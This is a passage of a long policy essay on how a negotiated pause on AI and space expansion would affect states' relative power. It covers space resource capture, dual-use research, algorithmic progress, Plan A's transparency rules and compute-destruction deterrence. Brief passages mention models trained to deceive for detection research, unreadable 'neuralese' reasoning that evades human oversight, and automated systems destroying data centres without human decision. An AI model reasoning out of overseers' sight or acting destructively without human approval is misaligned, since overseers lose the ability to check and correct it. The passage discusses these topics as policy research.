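These figures are speculative. The author expects a full set of collectors to take 20 to 60 years and says this range is subjective. The claim that 0.1 percent of the full set would supply 700 million times the Earth's energy looks like a mistake, since that share would collect only about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. One commenter compares the gap between today's technology and self-copying factories in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern car plant. Closing that gap would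 take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to keep secret.

Another commenter agrees that a one-year head start would be decisive, but argues that for this reason no state able to begin would let a rival get one. That is reassuring in an open race but alarming in a pause, because the states that honoured the agreement would be waiting while a violator got ahead. In the same discussion, Davidson guesses that there is so much room for growth on Earth that one country could become dominant without going to space. An agreement that froze technology and capped growth on Earth would close off much of that route and make space the more attractive one.

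A weaker state might also break out, because a country trailing on Earth could put a far larger share of its wealth into space than the leader would be willing to, and overtake the leader there.

The first state to expand into space might try to stop others from following. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* considers whether a state could do this by filling low orbits with sand or ball bearings after its own ships have left, and concludes that it would probably fail. The debris could make the most useful orbits unusable for satellites, but rockets would pass through quickly enough to survive, particularly with better shielding. The paper leaves open whether a state could block launches in other ways, such as with systems designed to shoot down missiles as they ascend.

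### Other stars

Interstellar probes would do little for a state's power at home. The nearest star is more than four light years away, and a colony there could not send useful help for decades. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a scenario in which one rival sends a ship to Alpha Centauri and another builds collectors round the Sun. The second would soon have the energy to launch thousands of faster probes, and it could block the laser beam that the first ship needed to speed up or slow down. The author gives a 70 percent chance that competition on Earth settles who controls the long-term future, a 30 percent chance that the contest for the Sun does, and almost no chance that the race to other stars does.

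Probes matter more for who gets the rest of the universe. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what happens if nobody agrees on how to divide it. In the model, colonists land at a star, build up an economy and launch probes towards further stars. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty systems, since police can't easily overtake a probe moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Whoever arrives first therefore owns the system. Colonies have different preferences, which they pass on.

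If colonies at the front of the expansion each founded two new ones on average, some could leave a little earlier or fly a little faster, accept more losses, and pull ahead. The front therefore keeps speeding up until each colony founds only one successor on average. By then, colonists at the front put all their resources into speed and into probes that can survive the trip. If one in a trillion plain probes gets through, then one in a million will get through if they penetrate twice as well, and one in a thousand if they penetrate four times as well. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy fuel and moves on. Few colonists stay behind to build lasting civilisations.

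In two versions of the model, colonists do best to wait until growth at home slows, because until then each year's delay lets them build many more probes. During a pause, states would therefore be most tempted to break out and send probes to other stars once growth had stopped, and least tempted during an economic boom. Delgado-Vega and Lee reached a similar conclusion about when to seize shares of a pie, using a different argument.

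In Hanson's argument, selection takes over only after many generations of colonies. He says the start of the process, where humanity would be, needs its own analysis. A state that cared about good lives could also send equally fast probes and decide later what to build at the destination. In the later *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that behaviour at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. If so, a treaty would have to come before the first launch, since nobody could enforce one afterwards among colonies many light years apart.

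### Delaying settlement or dividing it early

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, August 2025), MacAskill argues for delay for two reasons, which match the two kinds of harm above. Resources in the solar system could let one country or company dominate the rest, and nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside it. He calls the likely default "seizers keepers" and thinks it could waste almost everything of value. An agreement to leave space alone for now would also reduce the maximum size of the coming industrial boom about a billionfold, making it less destabilising.

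The restrictions he suggests range from outright bans, through rules that require other countries' approval, to non-binding agreements and norms. Some could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He would also add small clauses to new space laws, for example one that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few governments would resist such a clause now, because they think the question is remote.

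He wants big commitments to expire unless states renew them. His precedent is Intelsat, the multinational satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the agreements took effect four years later. The temporary start helped bring other countries in alongside the United States.

How much warning the 1 percent trigger gives would depend on how fast the space economy grows. If the space economy tripled every year while Earth's doubled, it would take a little over ten years to grow from 1 percent of the size of Earth's economy to the same size. If it doubled every month, as one commenter on the Forum post thinks possible, it would take about seven months, which is less time than the UN needed to produce its latest draft principles.

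*Space governance*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that delay is probably not feasible, because companies expect large profits and governments fear that a rival will dominate space. It recommends early agreement on how to allocate property, resolve disputes and restrict weapons. This is a fair criticism of an open-ended ban. But a division agreed today would lock in present views about who deserves what, which a period of reflection is supposed to prevent. A temporary ban with a date for negotiations therefore seems better, if states will accept one.

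### What a ban would have to define

Solar power in orbit is the hardest case because one satellite beaming electricity to a city looks like ordinary economic growth, while ten million look like capture. Computing in orbit will probably be the first to make growth and capture hard to tell apart. Leicht, in *Escape Velocity*, thinks that much of the computing built in the 2030s could end up in space, and Space4Peace's *Agentic AI* describes a Chinese plan for 2,800 computing satellites. Leicht points out that most ideas for controlling runaway AI assume that soldiers can reach a data centre and cut its power. Data centres in orbit would also undermine Plan A, in which each side keeps its data centres where the other can destroy them.

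A rule on where states can put solar collectors would be easier to check than a rule on what they use the power for, because the same panel can power a hospital, a mine or a weapon. If states could put collectors no further out than geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the collectors could catch at most about 44 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even with no gaps between them. That is still more than 200,000 times the energy humanity now uses, so the rule would also need to limit the total collecting area. Together, the two limits would keep the energy states could collect far below the Sun's total output.

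Negotiators would also have to decide how much material counts as taking resources. A Japanese mission brought home about 5 grams of asteroid and an American one about 120 grams, and hardly anyone objected. A limit in tonnes would allow scientific missions like these while stopping industrial extraction. It would have to cover everything extracted, not just what comes back to Earth, because a mission could use the material on site to build more machines.

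### What rivals could see, and when

The table gives rough judgements about how soon other states would notice each kind of capture and whether the taker could give the resource back.

| Capture | First sign | Could the taker give it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Panels on a desert or at sea | Satellite photographs, within days | Yes |
| Seabed mining | Ships that stay over one spot, within weeks | No |
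| Antarctic base | Flights and inspections, within a season | Yes, apart from any minerals |
| Moon base | The launch, at once | The site, but not the ice |
| Asteroid mine | The launch at once, its real purpose perhaps years later | No |
| Collectors round the Sun | Perhaps years at first, then unmistakable | Yes, if the owner agrees |
| Interstellar probe | The launch, if anyone is watching | No |

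Launch is the best time to check what states are sending into space. The venture capital firm a16z counts 14 organisations that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, four of them American and six Chinese, which is few enough that inspectors could examine their cargo. Once self-copying machinery was in space, however, monitoring launches would not show how fast it was growing.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a state might hide at that point. It could pass its project off as an asteroid mine, turn thin collectors edge-on to the Earth, or work on the far side of the Sun. The author puts the chance of success at 20 percent and expects any success to be brief. Telescopes in other parts of the solar system would make hiding harder. Large collectors are also easier to detect because they have to shed heat as infrared light. Hanson cites a survey of 230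 Sun-like stars, many light years away, that could rule out structures catching as little as 1 percent of a star's light.

How long rivals would have to respond after a sighting depends on how fast the collectors grow. Suppose rivals first noticed the collectors when they covered 1,000 square kilometres. The collectors would take about 17 years to catch a millionth of the Sun's light if their area tripled every year, and a little over two years if it doubled every month. An attack in the first months would face a few fragile panels and perhaps a small crew of robots, while a state that waited for proof of bad intent could face an opponent with more energy than every country on Earth combined.

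## Research that stays allowed

A state could learn how to build a decisive weapon without its rivals noticing, because no instrument can detect an idea the way telescopes can detect solar collectors. Much of the research it might learn this from would be legal during a pause.

A restraint agreement couldn't ban all research, because people would need some of it during the pause. The long reflection is itself a research programme, and Plan A exists largely to give researchers time to work on alignment. New diseases would appear over ten thousand years, and people would want cures for them and for the old ones. Inspectors would also need better instruments as states found new ways to hide things.

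### How harmless work adds to power

Medical research has affected wars before. American companies had 2.3 million doses of penicillin ready for the Normandy landings in 1944, while Germany had very little. Research with a peaceful aim can produce a weapon by accident. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader was looking for better insecticides when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and the German army soon took over the work. Researchers call results like these dual-use.

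AI safety research has already produced a large dual-use result. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted a way to give AIs goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small language model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. Later that year the company used a similar method to make ChatGPT. A treaty that allowed only safety research would have allowed the 2017 research.

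Research on verification has the same problem. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions, the AI Futures Project hopes to speed up the invention of reliable lie detectors, which would help inspectors check whether officials were lying about hidden data centres. A government could also use them to find foreign spies or remove every officer who privately opposed it. The group therefore wants the work done openly, so that no single government controls the technology.

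Even research in moral philosophy might not be safe. An AI that is very good at helping people think through their values would probably also be very good at changing their minds, and a state could use it on a rival's voters. The group wants to limit how persuasive AIs can be, but admits it doesn't know exactly how helping someone learn differs from convincing them that you are right.

Defence may be the most awkward case, because every state would want it and few would object to it. One question on the same list is how best to spend a defence budget of $100 trillion in the mid-2030s on protection against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and AI persuasion. A state that became immune to its rivals' attacks could attack them without fearing retaliation, so a good enough defence shifts power as much as a new weapon does. The group also hasn't decided whether the United States and China should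 ban weapons designed by AI. A state that secretly broke a ban could gain an advantage, but an arms race could follow without one.

Research can also give a state designs for weapons it hasn't built. In the late 1950s the Swedish government, undecided about whether to acquire nuclear weapons, limited its scientists to research on how to protect the country from them. As part of that research, they worked out much of what a Swedish bomb would need, because it is hard to study protection from a weapon without studying the weapon. Sweden gave up the option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to design and two to build. A state that completes the design during the pause is two years from having the weapon, while rivals that haven't started are twelve years away. States with millions of digital engineers could keep many such designs, and inspectors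 who looked for factories would not detect them.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Work on algorithms is the clearest example of research that adds to a state's power without new equipment. Better software lets a state train stronger AIs and run more digital minds on the chips it already has.

The most widely used estimate of how fast algorithms improve comes from Epoch AI, which in 2024 compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, a difference that becomes huge when compounded over a decade.

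| Time for the compute needed to halve | Improvement in one year | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 380 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 33,000 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 17 million times |

The pace of software progress since 2023 is also unclear. Epoch AI reports that the price of using a model fell thirteenfold a year over that period, but this doesn't measure the compute needed to train one. In its July 2026 list of open questions, the AI Futures Project named the current rate of software progress as the main source of uncertainty in its model of how limits on compute would slow AI.

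There is also some doubt about what the older figure measures. Epoch AI's estimate implied a roughly 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the best-known inventions of the period in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. An algorithm like that helps a state with many chips much more than a state with few.

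These trends may overstate the danger during a pause. Researchers made the past gains while their supply of chips was growing quickly, and they needed those chips to test ideas. If an agreement limited large experiments, progress would presumably slow, though nobody knows by how much. But small differences in pace add up. If North and South started level, and North's algorithms improved threefold a year while South's improved two-and-a-half-fold, North would get over six times as much as South from each chip after ten years.

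### Secret and published research

Suppose North has ten times as many chips as South and secret algorithms that are three times as efficient, giving it a thirtyfold lead in effective compute. If both states publish everything, the lead falls to tenfold, because publication removes differences in knowledge but not in hardware.

Publication also makes each state's strength easier to judge. Another of Fearon's explanations for war is that governments misjudge each other's strength because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its own. A state that can read its rival's research will still fear some of what it finds, but it will have to guess less about how strong its rival is.

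Another weakness of secrecy is that rivals can notice it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, although researchers had been making many discoveries in the field two years earlier. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained the design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

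The main drawback of publishing research is that it helps everyone, including states outside the agreement and anyone running a secret project. States also can't undo publication the way they can dismantle a chip factory.

### Plan A's rule

Plan A makes nearly all AI research public at once, which its designers call total research transparency. Companies still own their research data centres, but American and Chinese monitors log what happens in them, and anyone can see the code, the experiments and the training records. The public can also buy time on the machines and run the same experiments as the companies' staff. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would spread power across more companies and countries.

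Under Plan A, the weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI, stay inside the research site. The plan protects them mainly by limiting how fast any information can leave the site, to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a ten-terabyte model would take almost four months to copy out, even if nobody else used the connection, while a description of the algorithm that produced it would take less than a second. The plan can therefore protect finished models much better than it can protect ideas.

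The designers considered tighter rules, under which auditors would release edited reports, or researchers would live at the site and could not leave or send messages out. The designers guess, very roughly, that secret projects would get about 67 percent of algorithmic progress under full publication, 47 percent with edited reports and 14 percent with researchers confined to the site. They chose publication anyway because they worry more about governments writing bad rules than about secret projects, and they think outside experts can correct bad rules only if they can see the evidence.

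A staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, supports full publication on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When METR wrote a report on the risks from leading AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could remove whatever they liked from the published answers. For months only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything it had learned. Under full publication, outsiders could follow up anything that looked strange, and researchers at rival companies could point out rule violations as they happened. But the writer thinks governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors, because full publication would destroy some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China.

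In a race, publication also weakens the motive to look for dangerous techniques. A company has less reason to spend a billion dollars on a new design if every competitor can read about it the same day. It still has some reason, since the company that invents a method will usually be the first to use it well. Some progress is also hard to copy from a publication. A competitor can copy a new architecture from a short description, but it would struggle to copy thousands of training exercises built up over years, or software designed for one company's chips.

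### A public library of banned techniques

Plan A lets companies investigate new algorithms. The participating governments then decide which are too dangerous to use, but everyone can still read about the banned ones.

Every state's latent power grows as bans accumulate. Suppose the techniques that governments ban each year would have doubled the efficiency of AI training. After ten years, a state that ignored the bans could get about a thousand times as much training from each chip. If every state ignored them at once, their relative power would hardly change, because each would multiply its effective compute by the same amount. If only one state did, it could have a tenth of its rival's chips and still have about a hundred times its rival's effective compute until the rival followed.

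The bans could also cause quarrels. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan asks what the two governments would do if they disagreed about whether some piece of research was unsafe. They could complain or destroy each other's most valuable investments, but the critic sees no agreed procedure in between. This seems a serious gap, because a ban on a technique usually hurts some states more than others. If a method saves a lot of compute, the state with fewer chips loses more from banning it. Decisions that reflect bargaining strength may also be unwise.

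### What happens if the pause collapses

Plan A holds software back around 2030 while the world's stock of compute keeps growing. In his Forethought essay, Davidson warns that if the agreement failed, the accumulated compute and the banned techniques would be available at once for the intelligence explosion that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

His calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's model. AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so more compute means faster research. He takes the group's view to be that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, so the explosion would be 25 times as fast (5 × 5). By 2040 it has about 10,000 times as much, so the explosion would be roughly 600 times as fast (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625).

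The AI Futures Project's published best guess is slightly different, with a tenfold cut in compute making the explosion six times slower (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8). The table applies those numbers in the other direction, to an explosion that would have lasted a year with the compute of 2030.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
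| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe because some steps in research take time however many chips a state has, such as waiting for a long training run to finish or for a new chip to come back from the factory. If a tenth of the original year was such waiting, the explosion would take about 50 days after a collapse in 2033 and 37 days after one in 2040, on Davidson's figures. The extra compute of the late 2030s would then make little difference. But most governments need more than 37 days to negotiate an agreement.

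Idle compute does not change the balance of power during the pause, but it would make any later shift sudden, which is the dangerous kind by Powell's argument. More states could also cause such a shift, since Plan A leaves the rest of the world with almost half of all compute. A state that suspected another of planning one would be tempted to move first.

Davidson thinks how much harm the tinder does depends on how dangerous AI would be without a plan. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make matters much worse. If the risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

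Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to deter violations. The American data centres would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, and each country's chips would stop unless the other kept sending them permission to run. Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation within days. He also points out that a country deciding whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack has already lost its cities, whereas under Plan A a country would have to attack first, over a treaty violation, while its own economy was still intact.

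This gets harder with more countries. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, so neither could stop a European project alone. Davidson suggests handing the decision to reliable AI systems that would destroy the data centres without asking anyone. That would remove human hesitation, but a single false alarm could then wreck two economies, and the pause was meant to establish whether AIs are reliable.

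### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips and let AI improve through software. That would leave much less unused compute, so if the pause collapsed, the intelligence explosion that followed would be slower, and states would have less reason to fear sudden moves by one another.

Davidson accepts two large drawbacks. The first is that adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable. A very large model can reason in words that people can read, while a smaller model with the same ability may have to reason in numbers that nobody can interpret, which researchers call neuralese. Davidson replies that researchers will eventually need to learn how to align such systems. Planned Obsolescence notes that the four companies in METR's report all said they did not use them yet.

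The other drawback is that software leaks. If the world's stock of chips stayed fixed and algorithms kept improving at Epoch AI's central rate, then after about four years the 1.5 percent of chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss could do as much as all the world's chips could at the start. Across Epoch AI's range, this would take between two and a half and seven years.

To reduce this risk, Davidson would steer research towards algorithms that work well only with a great deal of compute, and towards software that runs badly on unapproved hardware. The MIT results suggest that such algorithms exist. A rule favouring them would be meant to stop small cheaters, but it would also strengthen the state with the most chips. For example, if doubling a state's compute multiplied its effective compute by 2.5 instead of 2, the American lead of ten to one would become an effective lead of about twenty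 to one.

Davidson's best argument is that freezing hardware first keeps more options open. Governments that do this can still build more chips if software proves too dangerous, whereas governments that start by building chips will find it very hard to destroy them later, because the chips will be worth trillions of dollars. This is a good argument, but it is less one-sided than it looks, because knowledge is even harder to get rid of. After ten years of published software progress, governments could still build more chips, but they could no longer return to a world in which dangerous AI needs a huge data centre.

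A reader of the Forethought essay objects in a comment that software progress is much less predictable than hardware progress. Someone might invent, without warning, a method that learns from far less data. Governments can also count chips, whereas they would have to argue about which research was acceptable. The AI Futures Project thinks its own plan might be easier to enforce if it limited AI mainly through compute. Both may be right, since a freeze on chips is easy to check but its effect on AI is hard to predict.

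The choice of which research to allow affects relative power mostly by determining which differences between states persist. A freeze on chips preserves the hardware gap and makes any secret algorithm more valuable. States that choose it have more reason to insist on publication, but publication is also what would help hidden projects most. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, though he leans towards starting with software.

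### Three treaties that left research open

Governments have often banned a weapon while allowing research on it, and three cases show what they then argued about.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, but it allowed research. American negotiators told the Senate that the ban on development applied once a prototype left the laboratory for field tests. They chose that line because satellites could observe field tests but not work inside a laboratory.

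The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's limits on testing held until the United States wanted to go beyond them. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space, and in 1985 his administration claimed that the treaty allowed the testing of space weapons based on new principles, such as lasers. Many senators rejected this reading, and the administration said it would keep to the old one in practice. In Reykjavik the following year, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to get rid of their ballistic missiles. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted the space programme confined to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. They disagreed about how much to fear research that might lead nowhere, and the United States never deployed the space weapons.

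The treaty also left the United States with latent power. The country withdrew in June 2002 and had an interceptor in a silo in Alaska about two years later, partly because the treaty had let it test land-based interceptors at agreed ranges.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping germs in types and quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification, so vaccines and other defensive work are legal. The convention has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, went on to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

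Honest defensive work can look like a violation. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well it would spread germs. American officials had disagreed about whether this was legal, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans equipment for delivering germs as well as the germs themselves. The government maintained that the work was defensive. Weeks earlier, it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because inspectors might expose its defences. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty when they train models to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception.

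The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans only nuclear explosions. It isn't in force because several countries that must ratify it haven't, but most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s. A worldwide network of stations monitors for explosions, which makes this line easier to check than either of the others. The remaining disputes are about very small explosions. In 2019 American officials said Russia had probably carried out tests that released a little nuclear energy, which Russia denied.

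The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and has since maintained them with supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments too small to start a chain reaction. Maintenance has also improved them. In 2017, Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol calculated that a new fuze, which engineers fitted while extending the life of an old submarine warhead, had roughly tripled the ability of American ballistic missiles to destroy hardened targets. The fuze, which sets off the warhead at a better height, didn't require a nuclear test, so a test ban could not have stopped it.

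India foresaw this problem. During the negotiations it argued that banning only explosions would let the established nuclear powers keep refining their weapons in laboratories. When the treaty opened for signature, the United States had records from more than a thousand tests to use in computer simulations, while India had records from only one test. India refused to sign, and two years later it tested five devices.

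## Unequal skill in using frozen technology

Even if a treaty had stopped the laboratory work India objected to, the established nuclear powers would still have had engineers with decades of practice. A research freeze doesn't affect this skill, which the accounting formula represents as *e*, the fraction of best practice that a state attains.

### Learning on the same machines

The standard example of growth without new technology is a steelworks at Horndal in central Sweden. According to Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, for 15 years from the mid-1930s the owners made only minor repairs and replaced broken equipment. Output per worker still rose by about 2 percent a year, or roughly 35 percent in total. The Swedish economist Erik Lundberg reported this in 1961. A year later the American economist Kenneth Arrow made Horndal famous by using it as evidence for learning by doing, the idea that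 people get better at a job by doing it.

Later economists doubted that experience explained everything. *Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity* (Hendel and Spiegel, 2013) summarises the dispute. One study attributes Horndal's growth to small changes in the machinery, a new organisation and harder work. A textile mill in Massachusetts made similar gains between 1835 and 1856, and researchers have credited both better relations with managers and a switch to more experienced workers. American shipyards in the Second World War seemed to learn very quickly, but much of their gain came from investment that earlier researchers hadn't counted. The ships built fastest also cracked more often.

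Hendel and Spiegel had better data than most. They studied a steel plant that made one product in one furnace, had almost no staff turnover, and doubled its output in just under 12 years. Investment explained about 15 percent of the increase and a bonus scheme about 18 percent. They could not trace the rest, about 3 percent a year in value added, to any particular event. The managers believed it came from constant small experiments, such as new ways of loading scrap into the furnace. Hendel and Spiegel have no direct proof of this, but the growth was smooth, as you would expect from many small changes.

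No treaty is likely to ban a new way of loading scrap, so this kind of growth would continue during a pause, though probably not for long. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones, and a factory with fixed equipment should eventually run out of new problems. At a car plant that Hendel and Spiegel mention, defects per vehicle fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks of production. Digital workers who shared everything they learned might use up the available gains even faster.

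If North's factories improved by 2 percent a year for 15 years and South's by 1 percent, North would finish about 16 percent ahead. South could then close the gap by continuing to learn after North had stopped.

### Putting machines in the wrong places

A country with good factories can also invest in the wrong ones. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, give the example of two firms with identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays high interest. The first buys machines it hardly needs, and the second goes without machines that would have produced a lot.

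Suppose each firm's output is proportional to the square root of its number of machines. If the favoured firm has 90 machines and the other has 10, splitting the machines equally would raise their combined output by about 12 percent.

Using data on Chinese, Indian and American manufacturers, Hsieh and Klenow calculated that if China had allocated capital and labour as efficiently as the United States did, its factories would have produced 30 to 50 percent more from the same inputs. Indian factories would have produced 40 to 60 percent more. Klenow (2022) later estimated that misallocation might account for about half of China's productivity gap with American manufacturing in 1998 and a third of India's in 1994.

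A state can improve at this quickly. China may have gained about 2 percent a year between 1998 and 2005 by reducing these distortions, or about 15 percent in total. India's allocation seems to have become slightly worse between 1987 and 1994.

The size of the estimates is open to dispute because errors in firms' accounts can look like misallocation, a problem Rotemberg and White (2017) examine and Hsieh and Klenow acknowledge. Comparing each country with the United States removes errors that all three countries share, but not any extra errors in the Chinese and Indian data. Still, cheap loans to favoured firms very likely do some economic harm. Automation would not end this favouritism, because leaders could direct robots to their friends' companies as easily as loans.

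### Spreading a technology through an economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that this broad kind of skill decides which great powers rise. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which eventually change most of the economy. Ding argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads these technologies most widely through its economy, whereas most earlier scholars asked which country invented them or led the newest industry.

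*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses Ding's historical cases. Germany had the best chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by using machine tools across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further and faster through the American economy. Ding credits education that gives many people ordinary engineering skills, from night lectures for British mechanics in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third. He therefore expects the United States to do better than China at spreading AI.

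His critics raise several problems:

- Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that its benefits can take a generation to arrive, which is too long for most politicians.
- David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up mainly because it had far fewer people than the United States. China has about four times as many, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the total.
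- Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether technology drives ambition or follows it, and want a clearer account of which institutions work.

Ding replies to Kang that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close to the United States on both, with about 85 percent of its output per person and 71 percent of its total output in the early 1990s.

Drezner's first objection matters less in a pause, since the agreement would fix the list of techniques and AI would certainly be on it. How much his second matters depends on the length of the pause, since a lag of a generation could decide relative power under Plan A but would hardly matter in a long reflection. For relative power, Kang's objection is compatible with Ding's theory, because a state's output depends on both its resources and its skill.

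The historian Victor Seow adds that spreading a technology isn't enough if people don't maintain it. He retells a Russian story in which a craftsman comes home from England with a warning that Russian soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust, but dies before anyone tells the tsar.

### Who uses AI now

Countries already differ greatly in how much they use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, mostly from data that Microsoft's own products collect. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 percent. The United States is only 21st, with 31.3 percent, although American companies build most of the leading models. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) reports one explanation, that a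 huge workforce takes longer to equip than a small, centralised one. If so, the largest powers might be among the slower countries to learn to use AI during a pause.

The next table compares richer and poorer countries. The figures up to early 2026 come from Microsoft, and those for the second quarter come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
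|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide in AI use as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio matters more for relative power, and it has barely changed. It also can't grow forever, because no country can have more than 100 percent of its people using AI.

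Microsoft attributes the divide to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills. Better AI can remove some other barriers by itself. South Korea's share of users grew by 43 percent between early 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft thinks this was partly because models had become much better at Korean.

These figures are a poor guide to skill. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that they leave out AI built into other software, and that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The figures also measure use rather than skill. TechCentral.ie's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports that 63 percent of Irish workers use AI at work but only 40 percent say they have had enough training.

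Countries' rankings depend on how adoption is measured. Ireland and France are far ahead of the United States in Microsoft's table, but Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judge in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe is probably somewhat behind the United States in AI adoption, and they report low adoption in European industry. Industrial adoption seems the better measure for comparing states' power.

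### The same weapons in better hands

Stephen Biddle, an American defence scholar, makes a similar argument about armies in his book *Military Power* (2004). Since about 1900, weapons have been so deadly that troops in the open don't survive long. The armies that do well have mastered what he calls the modern system, which, as the Washington Examiner explains, combines cover, concealment and dispersion. It also requires small units to move on their own initiative while others fire to protect them.

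Biddle tested his theory on three battles that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*. In March 1918 German troops broke through British lines after years of failed enormous attacks by both sides. In July 1944 the British sent about a thousand tanks against a smaller German force in Normandy after heavy bombing, but failed to break out. In the 1991 Gulf War, Biddle argues, American weapons were so effective partly because Iraqi troops had hidden themselves badly. He also used computer simulations and statistics on many wars.

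The first chapter, on Perlego, concludes that superior numbers "can be decisive or almost irrelevant", depending on how each side fights. Better weapons also widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, because each improvement does little harm to a well-hidden army but much more to an exposed one.

Reviewers differ on how strong the claim is. One 2005 review of *Military Power* takes Biddle to mean that the way forces fight matters as much as their numbers and technology, which is weaker than saying it matters more. Another review notes that he leaves out guerrilla and nuclear wars. Leaving out nuclear war is a serious limitation for a pause among nuclear powers. No one knows whether hiding will still work when cheap drones watch every field.

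The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) questions whether numbers, technology and the use of forces are the only explanations for victory. Trevor Dupuy, for whom the institute is named, tried to measure skill directly and estimated that German ground troops in the Second World War were about 20 percent more effective, man for man, than British and American troops. Other historians dispute his method, but the estimate suggests that large modern armies can differ in skill by about as much as competing factories do.

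### Whether AI advisers would make states equally skilled

AGI could eliminate these differences, because any government could ask it how to run a steel mill, where to invest or how to deploy a division. Every state would then have the best engineering, economic and military advice, and *e* would be close to 1 everywhere.

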